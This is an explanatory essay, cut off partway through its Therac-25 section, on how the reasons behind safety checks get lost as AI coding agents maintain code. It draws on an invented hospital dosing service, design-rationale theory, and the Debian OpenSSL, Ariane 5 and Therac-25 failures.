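# How safety rationale decays when AI agents maintain the codebase

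## What a safety rationale is and how a codebase loses it

Software that controls medical equipment, money or private data usually contains some lines whose only job is to prevent harm, such as by capping a dose or forcing a pause between two commands. The safety rationale for such a line is the explanation of which harm it prevents and under what assumptions. Any programmer can read what the line does, but the rationale is often outside the code, in a design note, an old exchange between reviewers or the memory of the engineer who wrote the line. Anyone who later changes the software without knowing the rationale has to guess whether the line still matters. Coding agents, AI systems that edit software themselves, now make a large share of those changes.

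A safety constraint is a limit that a system must respect to avoid harm, whether or not the code or the tests state it. A safety check is the code that enforces the constraint. Design rationale is all the reasons for a design decision, including the problem, the alternatives that the designers rejected and the assumptions they made. Safety rationale is the part of the design rationale that concerns harm. A constraint can go without a check for years while everyone happens to obey it, and a check can stay in the code after the dangerous machine it guarded against is gone.

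Programmers keep a system's files, with the history of every change, in a repository. To change the main code, a maintainer submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits for colleagues to review. The test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, and teams commonly refuse a pull request until every test passes. A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository, edits files and runs commands to complete a software task. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's agent Codex, contrasts these abilities with those of a chatbot, which replies to questions. Many repositories also hold a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads as standing instructions.

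### An invented example: the dosing service

In this invented example, a hospital runs a dosing service, a program that sends commands to an infusion pump. After giving a dose, the pump sends back an acknowledgement. Messages sometimes get lost on the network, so the service has retry code that resends the command if no acknowledgement arrives within ten seconds.

The difficulty is that silence is ambiguous. Perhaps the command never reached the pump, and then sending it again is correct. Or perhaps the pump gave the dose and the acknowledgement is late, and then sending it again gives the patient a second dose. After ten seconds the service has no way to distinguish these cases. The designers measured acknowledgements arriving as late as 180 seconds on a busy ward network, added a minute's margin, and made the service refuse any second command within 240 seconds of the last one. In simplified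 form, the code reads:

```
if seconds_since_last_command < 240:
    refuse()
```

The safety constraint here is that one prescribed dose must not reach the patient twice. The two lines are the safety check. The safety rationale is in a design note on the hospital's document server, and nothing in the repository points to it. The note records the harm (an overdose), the cause (a late acknowledgement), and the assumption that a pump which has given a dose always reports it within 180 seconds. It also records that the designers considered numbering the commands so that the pump could discard duplicates, but rejected this because this model of pump ignored the numbers.

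Two years later someone asks a coding agent to simplify the retry code. The agent finds a ten-second wait and a 240-second refusal that seem to do overlapping jobs, removes the longer one and runs the test suite. The tests use a simulator, a small program that stands in for the pump and immediately acknowledges every command it receives. In one test for lost messages, the simulator ignores the first command, and the test confirms that the retry delivers exactly one dose. This test passes with or without the 240-second refusal. No test covers a late acknowledgement, because nobody built delays into the simulator. Every test passes, and the suite finishes four minutes sooner because it no longer waits out the refusal. The pull request accurately describes simpler code and passing tests.

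On the ward, the service sends a command and the pump gives the dose. The acknowledgement takes 90 seconds to arrive, but the service resends the command after ten, so the pump gives a second dose.

A human newcomer with only the repository to go on could also have reasonably concluded that the two waits were redundant and made the same edit. The repository left out the fact that would have shown otherwise. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls this kind of omission intent debt, meaning a lack of goals, constraints and rationale in any form that people and AI systems can consult. Storey distinguishes it from technical debt, which is problems in the code itself, and from cognitive debt, which is the loss of shared understanding within a team. The dosing service could have no technical debt and still have a lot of intent debt.

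Storey's evidence is a single case from an entrepreneurship course, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. By week eight, one student team that was building quickly with AI found that simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when questioned, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not written the reasons down. Storey argues that intent, unlike messy code, is hard and sometimes impossible to recover after the decision is made. This closely fits the dosing service, where nobody can work out from the number 240 that it means 180 plus a margin, or that the 180 came from a busy ward network.

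### Deleted, unexplained and bypassed checks

Deletion is the easiest loss to see, because the pull request shows the two deleted lines and the repository's history records when they were removed. But a reviewer still needs a reason to object, and in this case that reason is stored on another server.

Now suppose that the agent leaves the lines alone and the hospital buys a new pump. If the new model discards duplicate commands, the delay is useless and makes a nurse with a legitimate second dose to give wait four minutes. If the new model can instead take 300 seconds to acknowledge a command, the delay is too short, and the patient can again receive a double dose even though the check works as written. The check has become an unexplained check, meaning that it remains in the code but nobody can tell whether it is still needed or still sufficient. Leaving it alone is the wrong choice with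 either new pump, even though it feels cautious. Only someone who knows the 180-second assumption can see that the delay should change, and in which direction.

A bypassed check remains in the code, but new code doesn't go through it. Suppose the hospital wants an urgent-dose button, and the agent writes a new function that sends commands straight to the pump. The old function still contains the 240-second refusal, any test of that refusal still passes, and a search for the number still finds it. But an urgent dose can now go through 20 seconds after a routine one. The same thing can happen without a new function. If the hospital starts running two copies of the service for reliability, and each copy keeps its own record of the last command, each enforces the 240 seconds on its own commands, but together they can send two commands within a minute.

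The distinction affects both what a study can measure and which remedies work. A study that counts deleted checks will miss the last two cases and will count an unexplained check as a success. As a remedy, the designers could have put their note into the repository, for instance as an architecture decision record (a short document stating one decision, its context, its status and its consequences). The agent simplifying the retry code could then have found it, and the buyers of the new pump could have used it to see what to reconsider. It would have been less useful to an agent building the urgent-dose button in a different file, unless something led that agent to the record. A test with a slow simulated pump would have failed as soon as the check disappeared, but it would have caught the button's problem only if it also sent a command by the new route.

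### What an agent has to go on

A language model works on the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. For a coding agent, this includes the user's request, the tool's built-in instructions, the context file if there is one, the files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run. The model also has general knowledge from its training, which may well include the fact that networked devices sometimes acknowledge late, but not this hospital's figure of 180 seconds. The design note reaches the context window only if someone has given the agent access to the document server and the agent looks there, either unprompted or at its user's request.

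Human maintainers also read only part of a codebase, but they pick up much of what they know without looking for it. An engineer may have sat through the meeting where the designers argued about the delay, or heard over lunch about a near miss on the ward. Two years later, that engineer sees the number 240 and hesitates before changing it.

Using a model does not by itself change it, so a new agent session starts from the repository, the context file and whatever notes the tool has saved. If a user explains the late acknowledgements to an agent on Monday and neither of them writes the explanation down, Tuesday's session begins without it. A reason can also be lost within one long session, because many tools replace older text with a summary when the context window fills up, and the summary can keep an instruction but drop the reason for it. Agents working side by side have separate context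 windows, so what a user explains to one does not reach the others unless someone or something passes it on. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. People also forget things and leave their jobs, but they usually remember an explanation for longer than an afternoon's task.

An agent's speed can help preserve a safety rationale, but it can also hasten its loss. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of the company's own AI use, reports that its model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, partly because people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads. An agent with that capacity could read the whole history of the retry code in moments,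 which a hurried human might never do, and would have a good chance of finding the reason if it was recorded there. But an agent that makes no more mistakes per edit than a person will still make more per month if it makes many more edits. Storey adds that the slowness of writing code by hand is useful because the effort leaves the programmer with at least a partial understanding of the system. A developer who accepts generated code may not gain that understanding, and is then less able to answer later questions about it.

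A person puzzled by a four-minute delay can also ask a colleague. An agent can ask its user, but nothing requires it to, and the user who requested a simplification may know no more about the pump than the agent does. Storey thinks current AI accepts underspecified requests and fills the gaps with plausible results.

People may be asking one another less as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on agent use among the company's researchers, shows fewer posts in a main internal channel for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI says agents are removing a bottleneck, which is probably true. The questions were mostly about getting experiments to run, so the figures are only indirect evidence about design reasons. Still, conversations like these are one way a reason passes from someone who knows it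 to someone who will need it. An employee quoted by Anthropic said that small requests for help used to create "a little mutual awareness" between colleagues, and that requests to Claude do not.

### How much of the code agents write

Agents now write most of the new code at the leading AI companies for which figures exist. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company warns that line counts almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's share was 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. It cautions that the share across the wider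 industry has not been measured.

Agents write most of the code, but people still step in often. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Each time people step in, someone who remembers the pump may mention it, but these chances are becoming rarer as the agents improve.

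A person might also catch the deletion when reviewing the pull request, but review is under strain. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents greatly increased the amount of code written but not the amount of software shipped. A French account, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, attributes the same pattern to human review and reports a 49% rise in review times. That rise could come from more careful reading or from a longer queue.

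Companies have begun to add automated reviewers. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it merges. Looking back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai, the company found that this reviewer would have detected about one in three of them. That is a substantial gain for defects that are visible in the code. In the dosing example, however, an automated reviewer that reads only the repository lacks the same information as the agent that wrote the change. A capable model might well use general knowledge to guess that a delay before resending a drug dose deserves a question, but it could not learn from the repository that this pump takes up to 180 seconds to respond.

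## Theory of why design reasons are hard to record and recover

The reason for the dosing service's 240-second refusal would fit in a few sentences, but nobody wrote it where a maintainer would find it. Researchers have worked on this problem since about 1970. They first invented notations for recording decisions, and later had to explain why so few designers used them. They also disagreed about whether any written record could give a maintainer everything the original designers knew.

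### Notations for recording an argument

Kunz and Rittel (1970), in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, proposed the issue-based information system (IBIS) for committees and planning agencies that make political decisions. Rittel later applied the same thinking to design. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, credit Rittel as the first to advocate documenting design rationale systematically. Rittel believed that design problems have no objective criteria for settling disagreements, so the reasons for a design have to be recorded as arguments.

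In IBIS, an issue is a question that needs an answer, a position is a proposed answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. According to Eight to Late's *The what and whence of issue-based information systems*, a blog history of the method, positions can respond only to issues and arguments can attach only to positions, but a new issue can arise from anything, including an argument. A 1988 version, in *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design*, also lets one argument support or attack another. The group settles an issue by persuasion or by a formal decision.

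The designers of the dosing service could have drawn this map:

```
ISSUE: How do we avoid a double dose when an acknowledgement is late?
  POSITION A: Number the commands so the pump can discard duplicates
    AGAINST: This pump model ignores the numbers
  POSITION B (chosen): Refuse a second command within 240 seconds
    FOR: The latest acknowledgement took 180 seconds; 60 more give a margin
      ISSUE: Does a pump that gave a dose always report it within 180 seconds?
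```

The last line is the most useful to a maintainer because it turns an assumption into a question that someone can ask again. If the hospital buys a pump that takes 300 seconds to respond, the answer becomes no and the argument for 240 seconds no longer holds. If the new pump discards duplicates, the objection to position A no longer applies and the hospital can reconsider the whole choice.

MacLean, Young and colleagues, in *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, offered a different notation, QOC, partly to help the original designers communicate with later maintainers. Its questions and options closely resemble the issues and positions in IBIS. The main difference is its criteria, which are standards for comparing the options. For the dosing service, they might be preventing a double dose, working with the pump the hospital owns, and letting a nurse give a legitimate second dose promptly.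 The delay does badly on the last of these, which the IBIS map omits because nobody raised it. MacLean and colleagues intended designers to build QOC alongside the product, as an account of the alternatives around it rather than a record of the discussion.

An IBIS map also has gaps. Eight to Late lists several, citing Conklin, who worked on a computerised version in the 1980s. The map normally leaves out who said what and in which order, and it doesn't show how sound its contents are. A maintainer would see the figure of 180 seconds without knowing who measured it, or on how many wards. Notes attached to the map could record this, but designers were reluctant to adopt either notation, despite some early successes with IBIS in industry.

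### Whether documents can carry a program's theory

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, which he called the theory of the program. He considered documents secondary, so a better notation would not have satisfied him. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person who has a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how to change it when the world changes.

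Naur's main case is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One team, group B, wanted to extend a compiler that another team, group A, had written. Group B received the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, instead of using the facilities that the documents discussed at length. Group A spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

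Naur argued that modifying a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought no set of rules could express that kind of resemblance, just as none can express the resemblance between two faces. He concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running, and that rebuilding the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He recommended that a new team usually discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

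The compiler case supports a weaker conclusion than that. Group A gave its corrections in words, so someone could have written each of them down. But nobody knew in advance which corrections group B would need, and group B did not make good use of what it had. Naur also complained that advocates of programming methods lacked controlled experiments, but his own evidence is experience, some of it second-hand.

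Parnas and Clements were more hopeful about documents in *A Rational Design Process* (1986). They agreed that real design is disorderly because clients do not know exactly what they want, important facts emerge late, and outside changes overturn earlier decisions. They advised designers to "fake" an orderly process by writing the documents it would have produced, much as mathematicians publish a polished proof and leave out the tortuous route to it. They still wanted the documents to record every alternative the designers had considered and rejected, with the reasons, and they wanted maintainers to revise every document that a change made false.

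Parnas and Clements blamed the poor state of most documentation on how people write it. Writers put facts down in the order they think of them, so readers cannot find anything. They also write near the end of a project, when the major decisions seem too obvious to mention, so they record only small details they might forget. Parnas and Clements proposed deciding beforehand which questions each document must answer, putting each fact in exactly one place, and using the documents throughout the design so that they are mature by the time maintainers need them.

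Their example is a 1978 requirements document for the software of the A-7E aircraft. Years later, testers still used it to choose tests, and maintainers used it to describe what could and could not change. This is one project, reported by people close to it, but it shows that a careful record can remain useful for years. It does not test Naur's claim about reviving a dead program, because people had kept revising the software.

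A coding agent that has only text is close to the case on which Naur disagrees with Parnas and Clements. Taken literally, Naur's paper rules out an agent ever having the theory of a program, since he thought theories were inseparable from human beings. But Ryle defines having a theory by what someone can do, and an agent that explains, justifies and modifies a program well would seem to meet that definition. On Naur's view, an agent with complete documents will still write patches that work but conflict with the design, especially when a request is unlike anything the documents' writers foresaw. On Parnas and Clements' view, an agent with a well-organised and current record should do about as well as a capable new programmer with the same record, and should make most of its mistakes where the record has gaps.

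The two views differ little over the deleted check, because the 180-second figure is a fact that one sentence in the right place would have conveyed. The urgent-dose button is a better test of the two views, because the agent has to notice that a new button is another way of sending a second command, which is the kind of resemblance Naur had in mind. A strong model may well notice this unaided, but it is much more likely to if the recorded constraint covers all commands, whatever their route to the pump.

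Naur's advice to start over is riskier for safety checks than for most code. Agents have made rewriting easy, and Storey suggests having them reimplement a feature so that a team can rebuild its understanding. But a team that rewrote the dosing service from its ordinary requirements could easily reintroduce the ten-second retry and leave out the 240-second refusal, because the reason for the refusal was never in those requirements.

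### Why designers leave the reasons out

Even if Parnas and Clements are right, somebody has to write the record. The capture problem is that the writer does the work and someone else benefits. The Design Rationale Group (2010) at MIT observed that designers already know how their product works and why, so they personally gain little from writing it down.

Making design reasons easier to record can make them harder to find. Horner and Atwood, in *Design Rationale* (2006), point out that free text is quick to write but hard to index, which leaves the reader to search through it. If searching takes too much effort, readers give up, and designers then have even less reason to write. Harrison, Avgeriou and Zdun, in *Using patterns to capture architectural decisions* (2007), note that architects often put off documentation to avoid disrupting their creative work, and by the time they return to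 it they have forgotten many decisions and the reasons for them. Other decisions go unrecorded because the architects did not realise they were making them.

People also leave things out on purpose. Horner and Atwood mention designers who do not want their deliberations scrutinized later, and staff who hide workarounds because admitting to them could harm the staff themselves. The motive to leave out a safety rationale could be especially strong, because after an accident, a note explaining how the pump might deliver an overdose would be evidence that the hospital had known about the danger.

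Even when designers record their reasons, the records answer only some of the questions that people later ask. Horner and Atwood report a study by Karsenty in which questions about design rationale were by far the most frequent kind in design evaluation meetings. The rationale documents answered 41% of them. That makes such documents worth consulting, but if a maintainer finds no reason for a check in them, there may still have been one.

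Agents could make design reasons much easier to record. The MIT group noticed that designers enjoy explaining their work to one another, and hoped to make the record a by-product of conversation. A designer who explains the pump to a coding agent has already produced the text, which only needs to be saved in the right place. Storey lists using AI to capture intent from meetings among emerging practices.

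But an agent cannot record a reason that nobody gave it. If a user asks it to document the 240-second refusal from the code alone, it might reasonably guess that the delay limits network traffic. This false explanation could be worse than none, because the next maintainer might remove the delay after a network upgrade. Horner and Atwood similarly warn that readers may draw wrong inferences from incomplete rationale. Storey also objects that generated documentation can give a team explanations without the thinking that would have led it to understanding.

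### How design knowledge vaporises

*Software Architecture as a Set of Architectural Design Decisions* (Jansen and Bosch, 2005) argues that designers' decisions are implicit in a system's architecture, its large-scale structure, but usually have no separate record that a maintainer could look up by name or link to a requirement. When nobody records the reasons for these decisions, the reasons are lost. Jansen and Bosch call this loss knowledge vaporisation, and think it partly explains why architectures are expensive to change and erode as they evolve. They propose treating the architecture as a set of decisions.

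A decision to leave something out is particularly easy to lose. Harrison and colleagues list these "non-existence decisions" among the kinds worth documenting. The dosing service's code looks the same as it would if its designers had never thought of numbering the commands. An agent could therefore add numbers as a modern replacement for the delay, putting the patient back in danger. A comment beside the 240-second check that explained only the late acknowledgements would not prevent this mistake, because the agent might believe it had found a better solution to the same problem.

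Harrison and colleagues also separate general knowledge, which an architect brings from earlier projects, from knowledge specific to one application. They propose using standard architecture patterns to save work, since published descriptions of a pattern already explain its usual benefits and drawbacks. The approach suits language models because they learn a lot of general knowledge in training. That knowledge would help an agent understand why systems often discard duplicate messages, but the hospital would still have to write down how this particular pump behaves.

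### Intent specifications and Chesterton's fence

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who had investigated the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, designed a specification format with a fixed place for safety rationale. In *Intent Specifications* (2000), she arranges a system's description in levels, from its purpose through its design principles and externally visible behaviour to the detailed design and the code. Each level gives the reasons for the one below. Links connect a hazard to the constraint that guards against it, and the constraint to the design features that enforce it. The specification also states the assumptions these depend on.

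For the dosing service, the top level would state the hazard (an overdose), the constraint (one prescribed dose must not reach the patient twice) and the 180-second assumption. The levels below would contain the principle of waiting until any late acknowledgement should have arrived, then the visible behaviour of refusing commands for 240 seconds, and finally the code. A maintainer could follow the links up from the two lines of code to the overdose, and the buyers of a new pump could follow them down from the assumption to the number that needs changing.

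An IBIS map is organised around what people debated, so it is most informative about choices that caused disagreement. Because an intent specification is organised around purpose, it can include a constraint that everyone accepted without discussion. It would also be more useful to the developer of the urgent-dose button, because the constraint applies to the dose and not to one function. But it requires more writing and has more links to maintain, which makes the capture problem worse. Teams in aviation or medicine may accept the extra work because regulators require documentation anyway, but most software teams have no such requirement.

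When no record exists, programmers often fall back on Chesterton's fence. In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first can explain what the fence is for, and may then allow its destruction. Chesterton's rule therefore permits removal once the reason is known, although people often quote the story as advice to leave old things alone. If the hospital learns why the 240-second refusal exists and buys a pump that discards duplicates, the rule allows it to delete the refusal.

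Chesterton's rule works well when the reason can be recovered. If the reason is gone, nobody can meet his condition, and a team that follows him strictly will keep every unexplained check forever. Sometimes investigation can replace the lost record. The hospital could measure the pump's acknowledgements again, for example, if anyone suspected that they mattered. A standing instruction that an agent must never delete a check it does not understand includes only half of Chesterton's advice, because it doesn't tell the agent to look for the reason. The rule also doesn't help the developer of the urgent-dose button, who is not trying to remove anything.

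### Whether intent debt is a new idea

In March 2026, Storey divided software problems into technical, cognitive and intent debt, giving some of these older ideas new names. Each kind of debt can cause the others. Missing reasons make it harder for new team members to understand a system. People who do not understand a system cannot write down its reasons and tend to make poor changes to the code.

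Cognitive debt is largely Naur's idea, and Storey credits him. Storey mainly differs in treating the loss of understanding as gradual, whereas Naur wrote of programs living and dying. The term has caught on quickly. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, and found reports that cognitive debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and its tests pass. Storey co-wrote the paper, and many of the sources responded to a post by Storey, although the team excluded those that merely restated it. The review is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but it does not estimate how common the problem is.

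Intent debt overlaps heavily with knowledge vaporisation and with the missing documents that Parnas and Clements wanted. Storey describes intent debt as a familiar challenge. Tavantzis and colleagues found that practitioners already used the term "knowledge debt" for missing documentation and for knowledge held by only a few people, whether or not AI was involved.

The concept of intent debt adds a distinction between what people know and what they have written down. Suppose the engineer who chose the 240-second delay still works at the hospital and remembers everything. Naur would call the dosing program alive, and human colleagues can maintain it safely by asking her. An agent that reads only the repository is no better off than if she had left. The program has little cognitive debt and a lot of intent debt, a combination that mattered less when every maintainer could ask her. Harrison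 and colleagues say unrecorded knowledge will eventually dissipate from people's heads, but it is unavailable to the agent from the start.

The word "debt" fits less well, because a borrower can normally repay a debt later at a higher price, while Storey accepts that lost intent is sometimes impossible to recover. There is also no established way to measure how much of this debt a team has, though Storey proposes regular audits that compare documented intent with actual behaviour. Some practitioners Storey quotes doubt that recording intent is worth the effort, because they expect to reconstruct whatever they need. That is reasonable when a wrong guess causes a visible and harmless failure, but in the dosing service a wrong guess could go unnoticed until it causes an overdose.

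## Accidents, experiments and surveys with human maintainers

In their dispute, Naur and the advocates of better documentation argue mostly from experience. Three well-documented failures from before coding agents existed give firmer evidence of how people treat code when they cannot see the reasons for it. A missing reason mattered most in Debian's encryption software, somewhat less in the Ariane 5 rocket, and least clearly in the Therac-25 radiation machine.

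### Debian's random number generator

OpenSSL is a library of encryption code that many web servers use. To make secret keys, it keeps a pool of unpredictable data. One function mixes new data into the pool and another hands out random numbers from it. In 2006 both functions contained the same instruction, as Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, shows:

```
In the function that adds data to the pool (the input line):
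    MD_Update(&m,buf,j);

In the function that hands out random numbers (the output line):
    #ifndef PURIFY
    MD_Update(&m,buf,j); /* purify complains */
    #endif
```

The instruction mixes the contents of a piece of memory, `buf`, into the pool. In the input line, `buf` normally holds randomness that the program has collected, for instance from the operating system, and none of it reaches the pool without this line. In the output line, `buf` is the space where the caller is about to receive its random numbers, so it contains only whatever an earlier task left there, which adds a little unpredictability at best. The `#ifndef` condition omits the output line from versions built for Purify, a tool that warns programmers when a program reads memory that nothing has yet filled.

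The safety constraint that an attacker must not be able to predict a key depended on the input line, even though neither line is a check in the ordinary sense.

Debian is a version of the Linux operating system whose maintainers adapt software that other projects write. In April 2006 a user, Richard Kettlewell, reported that Valgrind, a tool similar to Purify, flagged the output line in OpenSSL's random number generator. Kurt Roeckx, who maintained the package for Debian, saw that Valgrind also flagged the input line, because some programs passed in memory they had not filled. He proposed removing both lines.

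Roeckx first asked the OpenSSL developers' mailing list about removing the lines. He wrote that he had "no idea what effect this really has" on the generator, except that the pool might receive a smaller amount of unpredictable data (quoted in Klimov, *The perils of security tools*, 2008). An OpenSSL developer replied that he favoured removing the lines if it helped with debugging. *Security Flaws in Free Software* (2008) suggests that this developer may have thought Roeckx meant a special debugging version, not one that would run on millions of machines. Roeckx removed both lines, and Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006) records the bug as fixed on 14 May.

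With the input line gone, the generator mixed in the length of any new data but not the data itself. The main thing that still varied between runs was the process ID, the number the operating system assigns to a running program. According to the Debian Wiki, this left 32,767 possible streams of random numbers for each of three processor types, or 98,301 in total. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues estimated in *When Private Keys are Public* (2009) that an attacker could generate all the corresponding keys in hours to days. The attacker could then look up a server's public key in the list and find the matching private key.

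Luciano Bello discovered the flaw, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008 in Weimer's *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (2008). Debian advised users to suspect any key that an affected system had generated since 17 September 2006.

Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch the problem sooner, because a weak key could still encrypt and decrypt messages correctly. Even a test that looked for repeated keys might have generated thousands on one machine without finding a repeat, since Linux normally assigns process IDs in sequence.

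Reviewers had a similar difficulty. Tim Hudson had handled vulnerability responses for the security company RSA's developer products. In *The actual change* (2008), he admits that he missed the significance of the edit on first reading, although he already knew it had caused a serious flaw. The patch removed two identical lines, and he had to open the whole file to see that only one was safe to remove. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines of an agent's pull request would face the same problem.

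Restoring the input line did not fix the keys people had already made. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak certificates. Of the servers vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Some certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a server's identity, kept certifying weak keys long after the announcement.

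The only explanation in the code, "purify complains", recorded a symptom but not why the programmer had kept the line anyway. *The perils of security tools* (Laurie, 2008) quotes an exchange in which Eric Young, the original author, later took some of the blame for this. Ben Laurie, a member of the OpenSSL team, explained that the line was kept because computers more than ten years earlier had few good sources of randomness, so even leftover memory was worth using. By 2008 most operating systems provided better sources, and Laurie thought the concern might be moot.

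The input line was essential but had no comment, presumably because mixing in data is the whole purpose of the function that contains it. The omission resembles the kind Parnas and Clements complained about, where writers leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. The output line had a hint of a rationale, though it was no longer needed. A short comment saying that the output line was a minor extra, and that real randomness entered through the input line, would probably have prevented the mistake.

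OpenSSL's developers later added a comment saying that the output line's leftover memory was a small source of unpredictability and might trigger warnings. A Debian patch from 2010 still disables the output line, but Debian had restored the input line by then. Once the maintainers understood the difference between the two lines, they could delete the unnecessary one and keep the other.

The missing reason was only one cause. Roeckx made a change he knew he did not understand, and the developer who answered him apparently did not examine the code. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) treats the episode as a failure of two projects to work together. But Roeckx did ask the people most likely to know, as a careful maintainer should. An agent that consults its user before deleting a puzzling line could get an equally casual answer.

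### Ariane 5

The Debian maintainer removed something the system needed. In the Ariane 5 failure, engineers had decided not to add a check, and their successors kept a function the new rocket didn't need.

Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, ended after about 40 seconds. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble began in two inertial reference systems, computers that measure the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

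The software converted a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the value became too large, the conversion failed and the backup computer shut itself down. The active computer did the same a twentieth of a second later and then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

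The original engineers had foreseen that such conversions could fail, and they protected four of the seven variables they identified as at risk. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%. They reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This held for the horizontal bias on every Ariane 4 flight, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

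The board found no reference to this justification in the source code. The project partners had agreed on the assumption, but the amount of documentation effectively, though unintentionally, hid it from outside reviewers. A programmer reading the code could see that four conversions were protected and three were not, but couldn't tell whether the difference was deliberate. The unnumbered commands in the dosing service present the same problem.

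Writing the original argument beside the conversion might still not have saved the rocket, because the argument was weak from the start. The board found that the engineers had not fully analysed what values the horizontal bias could reach after lift-off. A comment that the value had "a large margin" would only have reassured the next reader. A comment stating the highest horizontal velocity at which the conversion was safe would have been much more useful, because an engineer could have compared that limit with the new rocket's trajectory. The board thought that declaring such limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that doing so would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5.

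Even then, someone would have had to compare the two numbers. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial system's requirements, so an engineer working only from those requirements would not have had the Ariane 5 figure.

The failed conversion belonged to a function that aligned the inertial system before launch. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The reason, by then more than ten years old, was that continuing the alignment let controllers restart an Ariane countdown stopped in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the system. They had used this feature once, in 1989.

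Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. The engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", which the board took to mean they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The function would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after it destroyed the rocket.

Chesterton's rule would have permitted removing the function, because its purpose was known and no longer applied. An agent could cause this kind of accident by deleting too little, or one like Debian's by deleting too much.

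The loss also depended on several other decisions. The specification required the computer to shut down after any software exception, because the Ariane programme had a culture of planning only for random hardware faults, which a backup can handle. Nobody tested the inertial system on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, and in 1992 the project decided to leave the real units out of the full-system simulations. The board concluded that specification and design errors had caused the loss, and that reviews and tests had not been adequate to detect them.

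Still, the Ariane 5 inquiry board put considerable weight on written reasons in its recommendations. It told the project to identify every implicit assumption that the code and its justification documents made about the equipment's values, to give those documents the same attention as code, and to find better ways to keep the two consistent. The board also praised the completeness and traceability of Ariane 5's documents, so a project can document its work thoroughly and still leave a crucial assumption where the people who need it will not find it.

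### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' documents and other records.

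AECL had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with a French company. Both were versions of older machines that could work without a computer, and they kept the usual hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. The Therac-25 software evolved from the Therac-6 program and borrowed routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know it contained Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

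Two fatal overdoses at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, show what the hardware had been preventing. In both cases, the operator typed "x" for X-ray treatment instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. One part of the program had already read the original entry and did not reread it, while another part positioned the equipment according to the correction. According to Leveson and Turner, the software seems to have had no check for a mismatch between the two. Simulations suggest that the first patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180.

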